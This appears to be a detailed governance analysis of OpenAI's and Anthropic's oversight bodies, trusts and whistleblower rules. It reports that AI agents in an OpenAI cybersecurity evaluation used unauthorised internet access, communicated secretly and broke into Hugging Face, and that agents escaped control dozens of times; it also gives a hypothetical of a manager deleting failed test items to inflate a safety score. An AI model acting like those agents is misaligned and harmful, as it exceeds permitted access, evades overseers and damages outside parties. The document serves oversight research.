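The restructuring also preserved an unusual promise in the OpenAI Charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI's leaders made this promise because they feared that a race in the late stages of AGI development would leave no time for safety precautions. Under the Charter, a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project will succeed within two years.

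This pledge addresses the argument that a company cannot pause alone without losing ground to its rivals. Two leading developers that merged their efforts would have less reason to hurry, though other rivals might still catch up. But OpenAI alone would decide whether a company such as Anthropic was close enough to AGI and careful enough to qualify. Its executives would find it easy to doubt the values of a company they had competed with for years.

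The pledge's legal force is also doubtful. The memorandum requires OpenAI Group to publish the Charter as the principles it will use to carry out its mission, and a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". Not For Private Gain argues that the pledge would have to be in the certificate of incorporation to bind the company legally, and it isn't. OpenAI would clearly breach the memorandum if it deleted the Charter from its website, but the attorneys general would have a much weaker case if it kept the Charter and concluded that no rival qualified.

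OpenAI gave up a related protection in the restructuring. It no longer reserves AGI technologies for the nonprofit to govern or excludes them from Microsoft's rights to its intellectual property.

These questions may soon be practical. Not For Private Gain's (2026) review of OpenAI's first year under the agreements cites an August interview in which Altman said he expected the company to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. The coalition wants OpenAI to confirm that it still accepts the pledge and to explain what it has done to prepare for it.

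### Two requests for delay

The best evidence of how the SSC uses its powers is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI. Not For Private Gain quotes the transcript, in which he said that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay". He said its members had also held up models on many other occasions by asking for more information before their final review, and that there had been no pushback.

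This testimony shows that the committee does more than receive briefings. The mention of a final review suggests that it normally examines important models before launch, which is closer to a right to approve releases than to a power to stop them in an emergency. Unlike in 2023, the directors got the delays they asked for without dismissing anyone or provoking a staff revolt.

But Kolter did not identify the models or say how long the delays lasted. A week's delay for an extra test would do OpenAI little harm, so executives would have little reason to resist it. The lack of pushback could mean that they accept the committee's authority, or that the committee has never asked for anything they badly wanted to refuse. "Requested" is also a mild word for a body that can order a halt. As far as the public knows, the committee's ability to hold back a flagship model for months, while customers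 wait and a rival launches, has not been tested. OpenAI has not described the committee's part in releasing Astra.

Kolter testified about two months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. That incident put much more strain on the nonprofit's oversight.

### Who knew what before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of the dates below. The June 27 and July 7 entries come from Not For Private Gain, which cites OpenAI's technical report for the June decision.

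| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team noticed unauthorized communication by an AI agent and internet access that the company had not allowed |
| June 27 | Staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required" |
| July 5 | Security staff opened an incident after an outage the day before |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumed the evaluations after partial repairs |
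| July 10–13 | The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, without knowing whose models were responsible |
| July 19 | An alert led OpenAI to investigate and to start stopping the evaluations |
| July 20 | OpenAI connected its models to the attack |
| July 21 | OpenAI announced its involvement |

At least three times before the attack, someone at OpenAI had information that could have justified stopping the evaluations. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company wrote that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The company also said that the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the agents' message board or understand how much the agents were communicating, although another team had seen signs of this in May.

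There is no public record of what the SSC knew during these weeks. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) said it was "regularly briefing" the committee on the new controls and their effects. Three days later, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the committee was overseeing the company's review of the incident. OpenAI also promised to take the finished review to the SSC and the Safety Advisory Group. All these statements concern the period after the attack. If the leaders handling the incident did not know what their colleagues had seen, a committee of part-time directors probably did not either.

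The SSC's best-known power, to halt a launch, would not have helped, because the model that drove most of the attack was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The SSC could have used its wider authority over development, for example by requiring OpenAI to monitor every cybersecurity evaluation, but only if its members had known that OpenAI was running such tests without its usual monitors. The chair has a right to everything the company's directors receive, but that would not include this information if the directors had not been told either.

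The mission-only rule is similarly limited because it applies to directors, and employees seem to have made the decisions of June 27 and July 7. An employee who resumes an evaluation to keep a project on schedule does not obviously violate a rule about what the board may consider. Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule because the incident raises doubts about how the company prioritizes safety. The coalition's concern is reasonable, since directors are still responsible for the priorities they set for management, but the incident is weak evidence that any director put money before the mission.

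In similar accidents, Anthropic's and Meta's models also gained unauthorized access to outside systems during testing, so a different board structure would not necessarily have prevented the attack. Not For Private Gain describes OpenAI's case as arguably the most serious, partly because hundreds of agents worked together and partly because staff had found the problem early but did not fix it properly.

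### California sues the Foundation too

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued both the Foundation and OpenAI Group, alleging unfair business practices and a public nuisance. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the Hugging Face hack "entirely foreseeable" and blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said the suit singles the company out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. The spokesperson added that OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem and would keep working with Bonta's office.

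The court has not ruled on these claims. The complaint also raises doubts about how well the memorandum keeps the attorney general informed. The memorandum requires senior managers to be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and OpenAI to give the office timely information about its operations. Yet Bonta served a subpoena on September 30, and alleges that OpenAI answered mainly with public material and redacted messages. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing and had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. If that is right, a year of scheduled meetings did not fully inform the attorney general about the problem.

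### Nine directors on both boards

In its September 2026 review, the coalition Not For Private Gain listed ten Foundation directors. All except Kolter also sat on OpenAI Group's board. As Foundation directors, those nine were supposed to supervise decisions they had made or overseen at the company. The coalition adds that six of the ten had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. D'Angelo's company, Quora, is a major OpenAI customer. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July, run financial companies that are also customers.

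Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors who serve on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The memorandum's remedy is an annual training session on the directors' separate duties, which seems modest for such a large conflict.

Having nine people serve on both the Foundation's board and the company's has some practical benefits. Directors who sit on the company's board hear about its plans early and can question executives in person. A completely separate Foundation board might know less, and a serious disagreement between the two boards could lead to a crisis like the one in November 2023, when the board fired Sam Altman. Still, these benefits don't require so many shared directors.

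OpenAI's main response has been to appoint Paul Christiano to the Foundation's board. The agreements gave the Foundation until late October 2026 to have a second director who does not serve on the company's board. The Foundation announced Christiano's appointment on September 9, about seven weeks before the deadline. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and advises the US government body that evaluates advanced models. He joined the SSC and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. The Foundation called him an "independent voice" and said that people who will challenge prevailing assumptions make its governance stronger.

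*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the restructuring, accepts that the appointment met the requirement, but only barely. Nine of the 11 directors still serve on both boards. California's memorandum refers to a "current" Foundation director, which suggests that an existing member might have left the company's board instead. That would have reduced the overlap, but adding a new director left it at nine.

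Christiano seems unlikely to simply approve what management wants. The week he was appointed, he wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. By November, he put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He also said "I think they should stop that right now" about some of the work AI companies are doing on algorithms.

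The SSC's authority over development could in principle cover such work at OpenAI. But Christiano is one member of the committee, and if the four directors OpenAI named in 2024 are still on it, three of the five also sit on the company's board, so he would need to persuade at least some of them. There is no public sign that the committee has ordered OpenAI to stop this research.

### Who does the committee's legwork?

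The SSC's part-time members need help to check what executives tell them, but the coalition Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mainly for its grants and general operations, and had no chief executive when the coalition wrote.

OpenAI's position, as far as it has stated one, is that the company's own staff can support the committee. In its 2024 announcement, OpenAI promised regular reports on current and future models and regular contact with the safety and security teams. At the *Musk v. Altman* trial, Taylor called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization" and the commercial company the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Taylor was answering a question about safety research staff, so this was not a denial that the Foundation has an oversight role. The description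 is still odd, because Taylor chairs a board whose committee can overrule the company on safety.

Company staff know the models best, and the Foundation would waste effort by duplicating all their work. But those staff report to the executives whose decisions the SSC reviews. A few investigators who worked only for the Foundation, or outside assessors working inside the company, would give the SSC the kind of independent check that a bank's board gets from its internal auditors.

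The Foundation could probably get this help if it insisted. The memorandum requires OpenAI Group to provide, at no charge, the people and resources the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides. So if the committee lacks investigators, the board has probably not pressed for them. The company may already lend the committee staff under this arrangement, but OpenAI has not published the agreement or said what it provides.

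### What counts as "safety and security"?

The mission-only rule and the SSC's approval right both apply to "safety and security", but OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets that phrase. Some decisions clearly fall under it, such as releasing a model that can help attack power grids, while others clearly don't, such as choosing the color of an app's icon.

Many important decisions fall in between. Not For Private Gain cites a press report that OpenAI used a technique in Astra that makes the model cheaper and more capable but harder to monitor. If the company treated using the technique as a safety decision, its directors would have to ignore the savings, and the SSC could reject it. If the company treated it as an ordinary research choice, it might weigh the savings and never consult the committee. The coalition also asks whether the SSC reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.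 In 2025, the coalition had already regretted that the rule does not explicitly cover lobbying.

A broad phrase has some advantages, because any detailed list would soon leave out a new danger. The memorandum also requires SSC members to consider only the mission in everything they do in that role, including any subject the committee takes up. The risk is that the company's managers decide which subjects reach the committee. OpenAI could answer much of this criticism by publishing the contract and the 2024 resolution.

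### The first mission report

OpenAI must also publish a report at least once a year demonstrating its progress toward the mission. The restructuring closed on October 28, 2025, so the first report was due around the end of October 2026. OpenAI does not appear to have published it by early December.

Outsiders can check whether the report is on time more easily than they can check almost any other commitment in the memorandum, and meeting the deadline takes OpenAI very little effort. A late report would not endanger anyone directly, but if the company misses the date without explanation and the attorneys general do not object, it may expect them to be as lenient on harder questions.

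The memorandum sets few requirements for the report's contents, so OpenAI could fill it with medical research and grants. Not For Private Gain wants to know when the SSC has delayed models, when it heard about the incidents that led to the Hugging Face attack, and whether the Foundation has its own lawyers. The answers would show whether the committee acts on information it gathers itself or mostly reacts to what executives bring it.

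### What a stock listing would change

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock listing in June 2026 (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). The finance chief told employees in August to expect a listing by 2027. In September, Altman ruled out listing in 2026 and cited concerns about AI safety, according to Sacra, an investor-data company.

Listing OpenAI's shares on a stock exchange would not automatically end the Foundation's control. The Class N stock would keep its powers unless the Foundation agreed to change them, and California's attorney general would receive 21 days' notice of any change that materially weakened them. But investment banks may ask for simpler terms, because some investors will pay less for shares in a company whose directors must sometimes ignore shareholders' interests. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's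 powers and the SSC's contract will survive a listing.

If OpenAI sold shares to the public, people would probably learn more about the arrangement. It would have to describe the important limits on its management in a prospectus, and a committee that can halt its main products seems important enough to include. The prospectus might therefore show how OpenAI defines "safety and security" before any mission report does.

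Directors would also face more pressure not to delay a release. If the SSC held back a major model, investors and employees who own stock would see the effect on the share price within minutes. At present, those employees can sell only when the company arranges it, as in a recent sale of about $7 billion. Once they could sell on any day, a long safety delay might cost them money immediately, and the directors learned in 2023 how much the staff's support matters. Investors would probably find a delay more reassuring if OpenAI's managers chose it, as Anthropic's did in November, than if the Foundation imposed it against management's wishes.

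## How much control do Anthropic's trustees have?

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a group of outside overseers, can choose a majority of Anthropic's directors, but it does not manage the company, and most releases don't need its permission. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, its seven co-founders gained a majority of the votes on most other matters. The co-founders may also be able to overrule the trust if enough employees agree.

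### A trust without beneficiaries

The LTBT is a purpose trust, which trustees manage to achieve a goal (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). In an ordinary trust, trustees look after property for particular people, such as the children of someone who has died, and these beneficiaries can go to court if the trustees mismanage it. The LTBT's trustees look after a special class of Anthropic's stock, Class T, and their job is to hold Anthropic to its mission of developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

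A purpose trust has no beneficiaries who can sue the trustees, so the trust agreement has to specify who can. In 2023, Anthropic's agreement gave this right to the company and to groups of stockholders who had held a large enough stake for long enough. Anthropic could therefore sue to enforce the trust against the trustees who oversee it, but members of the public apparently could not.

Anthropic created the trust in 2023, at the end of a funding round. In a public benefit corporation, stockholders normally elect the directors, and only stockholders can sue them for neglecting the public benefit. Anthropic wanted its directors to have the "accountability and incentives" to balance profit and mission when a decision could have consequences far beyond the company.

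The trustees could at first elect one of Anthropic's five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. The board now has seven seats, and the trust can fill four. The trustees also had a right to advance notice of certain major actions. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, these include transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

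### Four trustees and an empty seat

The trust has five seats. In late October 2026, four people held them:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, who led the US Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis and joined the trust in July, as Anthropic (2026) announced
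- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, who joined in October

According to Anthropic, trustees serve one-year terms, and the existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic". This consultation gives Anthropic's managers some influence over who will oversee them. Stockholders have no vote, which protects the trustees from investors but leaves few people able to replace a trustee who does the job badly.

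The trustees hold no equity in Anthropic, but they are not fully independent of it because they can later take jobs there. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job affected his judgment as a trustee. But a trustee who hopes for a senior position has an incentive not to antagonize the people who could offer it. A waiting period between the two roles would reduce that incentive.

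Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Its current membership supports this view. Anthropic lists AI safety first among the trustees' areas of expertise, but none of the four became known for work in that field. They may struggle to challenge a technical claim, such as that a filter is strong enough, unless they have their own advisers. But overseeing a company also requires noticing when executives are making excuses, and someone who has run a central bank or a large scientific project has had practice at that.

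### Five classes of stock

Anthropic's public offering of 1.127 billion shares closed on November 20, according to Anthropic (2026). At $83 each, the shares were worth about $94 billion. Existing stockholders sold only about 2% of them, and the proceeds from the rest went to the company, based on figures in *Anthropic prices initial public offering* (Anthropic, 2026).

The buyers received one of five classes of stock. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26, separates the right to a share of the company's profits from the right to vote.

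| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | General matters, with one vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own | General matters, with 50.1% of all votes | No |
| T | The LTBT | The election and removal of Class T directors | No |
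| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Class F and Class T each consist of a single share. However much Class A stock Anthropic issues, the founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and all the Class A holders together have the other 49.9%. According to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the seven founders also hold about 240 million Class A shares each. Together, those shares are roughly a tenth of the company, so the founders' voting power is about five times their financial stake.

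Amazon and Google have invested heavily in Anthropic, but their Class N stock carries no ordinary vote. They still have some influence through contracts. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. Anthropic has kept the targets secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether a long safety delay would put that money at risk.

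### Electing a Class T director

Only the trust votes on the four Class T seats, so the trustees could elect a candidate even if the founders and every public stockholder objected. They can also remove a Class T director.

The trustees have not always used this power fully. In early October, three of their directors were in office: Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former White House official Chris Liddell and Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan. A fourth, Jay Kreps, had resigned in May, and loops found that the trustees had not replaced him by October 7. Narasimhan had joined on April 14, so the trust had four directors in office for at most seven weeks before October 7.

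The trustees had the right to elect a majority of the board, but they left the seat empty for more than four months, so the board had three directors elected by the trust and three others. Under the certificate of incorporation in force before the listing, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest. If the two groups had disagreed about a release that summer, he could have settled the matter in management's favor.

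### Electing one of the other three directors

The founders' Class F stock lets them decide who fills the remaining seats. If the founders support one candidate and every Class A stockholder supports another, the founders' candidate wins by 50.1% to 49.9%.

The founders cast these votes as a group. They are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Christopher Olah, Jack Clark, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown. If they can't reach a majority, the share's votes are generally divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes. So if the founders were deadlocked and an outside candidate won 70% of the Class A votes, the candidate would also get 70% of the Class F votes and would win. Public stockholders can therefore decide an election, but only when the founders can't agree.

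With all seven founders in the group, four are enough to control the share. The share lapses if the group has fewer than three founders for 90 days. If three were left, two could apparently control most of Anthropic's votes.

After Class F ends, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Only about a third of the seats will come up each year, which should slow any takeover of the board. Class T has no expiry date, so the trust would still choose most of the directors. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic at that point.

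### Changing or overriding the trust

Before the listing, critics worried mainly about investors. In June, Fortune (2026) covered a paper that rated Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's but noted that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust. Fortune called this power a "kill switch" in a subheading. A few large investors with enough votes could get rid of the trustees just when the trustees were blocking a profitable release.

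The formal thresholds were high. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a reference page that uses an AI model to check its facts, describes one route that required 85% of the voting power and another that depended on 75% of the founders' voting common stock. These figures come from an older version of the certificate, predate the listing, and may no longer apply.

Anthropic had already changed the certificate by September, and loops found nothing in the new version that let stockholders override the trust. Turning Class T into ordinary stock required the trust's consent as well as supermajorities of several other classes. From this, loops inferred that any way of dissolving the trust without its consent must be in the trust agreement, which was still secret.

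Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26. Two days later, Mowshowitz concluded from a close reading that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, but his summary doesn't specify how large a vote they would need. The prospectus cover states only that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove the Class T directors, which leaves room for unspecified exceptions. The exact terms should be in the certificate and the trust agreement, which Anthropic filed with the prospectus.

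Class E stock gives employees no money and no vote in ordinary elections. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes it as carrying votes on "specified protections". Its obvious purpose is to require employees' agreement before something important can be changed, most likely the trust.

Mowshowitz is probably right that the founders and employees could overrule the trust, but how much this weakens the trust depends on what overruling it would involve, which is less clear. If the founders and employees could only reverse one of the trustees' decisions, the trustees would stay in office and could try again. If they could dissolve the trust or take away its share, the threat alone might make trustees hesitate to oppose management.

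The founders' new share also changes the older worry about investors. Suppose an override required a certain percentage of all votes on general matters, including the founders' 50.1%. Investors have at most 49.9%, so they could never reach a majority by themselves, while the founders would start with more than half. The table shows how much of the Class A vote the founders would need to add if everyone voted.

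| Votes required for an override | Share of Class A votes the founders would need |
|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 33% |
| 75% | 50% |
| 85% | 70% |

These thresholds are illustrations, and the real override may count employees' votes separately. Either way, an override seems to require the founders' agreement. Before the listing, the trustees had to fear investors who wanted faster growth, but now they have more reason to fear the founders. Two of the founders are the chief executive and the president, whose decisions the trustees may need to oppose.

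Employees might protect the trust by refusing to support attempts to weaken it. Many of them presumably joined Anthropic partly because of its promises on safety, and Class E lets them object by voting instead of threatening to resign. But they also own shares whose value may depend on the next release, and they work for the founders. In November 2023, more than nine in ten of OpenAI's employees sided with their chief executive against the board.

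Managers also influence who can vote, since they hire and dismiss employees. Rijo reports that employees lose their Class E stock if they join a competitor. This stops rivals from gaining influence over Anthropic, but it also removes the vote of someone who leaves for a rival because of safety concerns.

### Can the trustees stop a release?

The trustees' power to choose directors is separate from the power to decide whether to release a model. According to Popular AI, the prospectus expressly denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), the German version of a Wall Street Journal report, says that the trust can stop company decisions. This is true in a narrow sense, because certain Risk Reports need the trust's approval. To influence most releases, the trustees have to work through the board.

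Suppose Tarn, the hypothetical developer, has Anthropic's structure, and its chief executive releases the model whose biological-weapons filter failed its test. The trustees learn of the failed test the next day. They can immediately tell the chief executive that the release was a mistake, but the chief executive can ignore them.

They can then ask the four directors they elected to call a board meeting. If all four agree, the board can order the model's withdrawal by four votes to three. As long as customers use the model through Tarn's own computers, Tarn can cut off access within hours. The whole process might take a few days.

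Withdrawal takes much longer if some of the four directors disagree. If two of them side with management, it fails by five votes to two. The trustees could then remove those two. Delaware law normally lets stockholders act in writing without a meeting, so the holder of the only Class T share could do this in a day, unless Tarn's certificate forbids it. But removing them would leave two directors in favor of withdrawal and three against, so the trustees would also need to appoint two replacements, both of whom would have to vote for it.

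Those replacements could not simply follow instructions, because they would owe Tarn the same legal duties as any other director and would have to inform themselves before voting. Trustees might manage the process in a week or two if they had kept a list of willing candidates, but otherwise they might take months, as Anthropic's did over the seat that Kreps left. By then the model could have spread dangerous information that nobody could take back.

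The chief executive could also fight back. If the founders and employees had the power that Mowshowitz describes, they could try to overrule the trustees. Staff might also threaten to leave. The trustees would have a better chance of prevailing than OpenAI's directors had in 2023 if they could show everyone the failed test.

Anthropic's trustees have more control over who sits on the board than over what the company releases, and replacing directors is a drastic response to a disagreement about one model. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has a more useful power in such a disagreement because it can halt a release without replacing anyone.

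The trustees could get closer to OpenAI's arrangement without changing the certificate. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, and in October its members were Liddell and Narasimhan, both elected by the trust. With all four trust seats filled, the trust's directors could outvote the others and require the committee's approval before any release above a certain level of capability. A later board could repeal the requirement, but management could not repeal it alone. If the trustees want influence over releases, they should probably start looking for directors who would support such a rule before a dispute begins.

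### Protection from investors, or unchecked power?

Anthropic's founders sought their voting share shortly before the listing. In September, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking stockholders to approve it.

The main argument for the Class F share is that public investors might punish caution. If Anthropic delayed a model for a year, an investor could buy a large stake, blame the founders for the lost revenue and try to replace the directors the trust does not choose. Without the share, the founders would be vulnerable because they own only about a tenth of the company and have each promised to give away 80% of their holdings. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* notes that the founders of Meta and Snap hold similar voting rights.

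Anthropic announced its training delay on November 30, ten days after the offering closed. The founders knew that angry stockholders could not outvote them. It is hard to say how much that mattered, since the share price rose and there was little anger among stockholders.

Companies controlled by their founders can still be good investments. Lichtenberg cites research by Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, on technology companies that listed in the United States after 1980. Those with more than one class of stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class lagged by 2.4 points. The voting rights need not have caused the difference, because successful founders may be better placed to demand extra votes, and the figures do not measure safety.

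The argument against founder control is that public stockholders could not vote the founders out, even for a reckless launch. In February 2026, months before the company had public stockholders, Anthropic's leaders dropped its commitment to pause. They may have been right, but investors were not the only possible source of pressure to keep going. The founders believe in their company's mission and compete with rivals they consider less careful, and either could lead them to underestimate a risk.

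The founders also have a large financial interest. At the offering price, each founder's shares were worth about $20 billion, and a founder who gave away 80% would still have about $4 billion. Founders can sometimes keep the votes attached to shares they give to charity. Rijo found two agreements that permanently let Dario Amodei vote shares belonging to charities.

Control by seven people is somewhat safer than control by one person, as at Meta, because four of the seven have to agree. If four cannot agree, the group's votes pass to the Class A stockholders. But the seven have worked closely together for years, two are siblings, and several hold senior positions at the company. They are not very likely to disagree about a release that most of them helped to prepare.

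Nasdaq's listing rules add little outside scrutiny. Because the trust controls most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some requirements on independent directors. KSL reports that Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee for nominations and corporate governance, which would normally consist of independent directors. The trust exists to keep the board independent of management, but its control of the board indirectly allowed this appointment.

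Founder control is much easier to defend when it limits only investors than when it lets the founders overrule the trustees. A founder majority on ordinary stockholder votes does little harm to safety, since most investors have no safety expertise and may well prefer faster growth. But the trust is the only body at Anthropic that chooses directors without needing the votes of founders or investors, and it is most useful in a dispute with management. The founders could give up any role in overriding the trust and still keep their protection from investors.

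A reasonable objection to making the trust completely secure is that five people who choose their own successors could also make serious mistakes, and neither voters nor customers can remove them. They might block a valuable model out of ignorance, or appoint a friend who is unfit to be a director. Some way to remove them is probably necessary, but it need not depend on the executives they oversee. For instance, a court could decide whether trustees had neglected their purpose, or an override could require separate majorities of employees and outside stockholders, with the founders abstaining.

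### What is still unpublished?

The trust agreement was secret for more than three years. On October 7, 2026, loops was still calling on Anthropic to publish it, and two weeks later Bilanz called the trust opaque. That criticism is now partly out of date because, according to Rijo, the 33 exhibits to the prospectus include agreements covering the trust and the founders. Outsiders should be able to check Mowshowitz's reading against the rules.

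An older voting agreement may still be missing. The certificate in force before the listing implied that the trust had joined such an agreement, which could have restricted whom the trustees elected. Rijo's list includes a stockholders' agreement but no separate voting agreement. The old agreement may have ended with the listing, or its terms may have moved into another exhibit.

The published rules also contain little about how the trustees use their powers. There seems to be no public record of the trustees removing a director or opposing a release. Anthropic does not appear to have explained why Kreps's seat stayed empty for so long, or what the trustees advised before the November delay. The trustees may have had very little effect, or they may be influential in private, since a company that listens to them would rarely give them a reason to object in public.

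Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) gives the trustees a closing commentary of about two pages. The company plans to publish the report every year, so the trustees have a regular chance to tell the public about a disagreement, but a model they objected to could be in use for months before the next report comes out.

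## Who would find out that a commitment was broken?

Anthropic's trustees and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can act on a broken commitment only if they hear about it. They have other jobs, and most of what they know about each company's models comes from the managers they oversee. A manager can leave them uninformed without lying, because people drop details when they summarize a technical finding for someone more senior. A detail that would have worried a director is easy to drop when everyone wants to launch.

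If news of a failed test must pass through three managers to reach the board, and each passes it on 80% of the time, the board hears of it about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). A second route that goes straight to a director and works half the time would raise this to 76%, provided nobody can block both routes. Directors who hear nothing can't tell whether anything is wrong, so they may never use their legal powers, even strong ones.

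Tarn, the hypothetical developer, has promised to withhold its model until its filter blocks 99% of a set of 500 dangerous requests. The filter blocks 470, or 94%. A manager decides that 28 of the 30 missed requests were unrealistic and deletes them from the test. The filter has now blocked 470 of 472, so the report to the chief executive and the board gives a score of 99.6%. Tarn schedules the launch for two weeks later. Ines, the engineer who ran the test, still has the original results.

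### Reporting it inside the company

If Tarn had Anthropic's rules, Ines could report the deletion anonymously or under her own name. Anthropic lets staff choose who receives a report, so she could avoid the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) and go to another executive. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, correct any breach it confirms and document its findings.

The board receives a quarterly update on all reports, including those the company judged unfounded, so an executive can't hide a complaint from the board by rejecting it. But if Tarn's investigator decided that deleting the 28 requests was a reasonable technical choice, the board might not hear of it until months after the launch. If the investigator confirmed the breach and considered it a material safety risk, the company would have to notify the board promptly, but could choose whether to tell the public.

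In its policy, Anthropic does not promise these updates to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). The trustees receive regular briefings on risk, but they might learn of a complaint only if a director or manager chose to mention it.

Anthropic also promises to protect people from retaliation if they report a problem, but doesn't specify how. Anonymity would give Ines limited protection, because so few people have seen the original results that the manager could probably guess who complained. Anthropic must share the complete Risk Report with at least 200 employees. If Tarn did the same, several engineers might notice that the published score was wrong, and any of them could report it.

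OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* similarly asks staff to speak up about anything that might break the law or company policy, or create a serious safety risk. It handles AI safety concerns separately from misconduct and prohibits retaliation.

### OpenAI's old exit agreements

An employee who can't resolve a concern inside the company can resign and speak publicly. OpenAI used to make departing employees sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company or risk losing equity they had already earned, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox in May 2024. The agreement also barred them from revealing that it existed.

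Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who later disclosed the unreviewed GPT-4 tests in India, refused to sign and expected to lose equity that made up about 85% of the family's wealth. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Piper then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. Within days, OpenAI removed the clause from its exit papers, told former employees they would keep their equity, and released them from the promise unless the company had made the same promise in return.

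OpenAI may never have carried out the threat, but the threat alone could keep people quiet. Outsiders could not tell who had stayed silent to protect their savings, or what those people might have disclosed.

Anthropic's current policy rules out such agreements. Any non-disparagement clause must leave people free to raise safety concerns and to reveal that the clause exists. Confidentiality agreements are separate, so under such a policy Ines could leave Tarn and call the launch reckless, but she might still break a confidentiality agreement if she published the test results to prove it.

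### Whom does SB 53 protect?

Under California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI that took effect in January 2026, a developer may not punish certain employees for making a protected report or use a policy or contract to stop them from making one. This protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, such as injuries caused by a model that its developer can no longer control.

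The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated SB 53. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It also requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, so breaking a policy in one may be enough to meet the second condition.

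Protected reports can go to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and inform officers and directors about reports every quarter. They must not share a report with any officer or director accused in it.

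An employee who sues has to show that their report contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons. This fairly demanding standard helps employees who can't see what managers wrote to each other.

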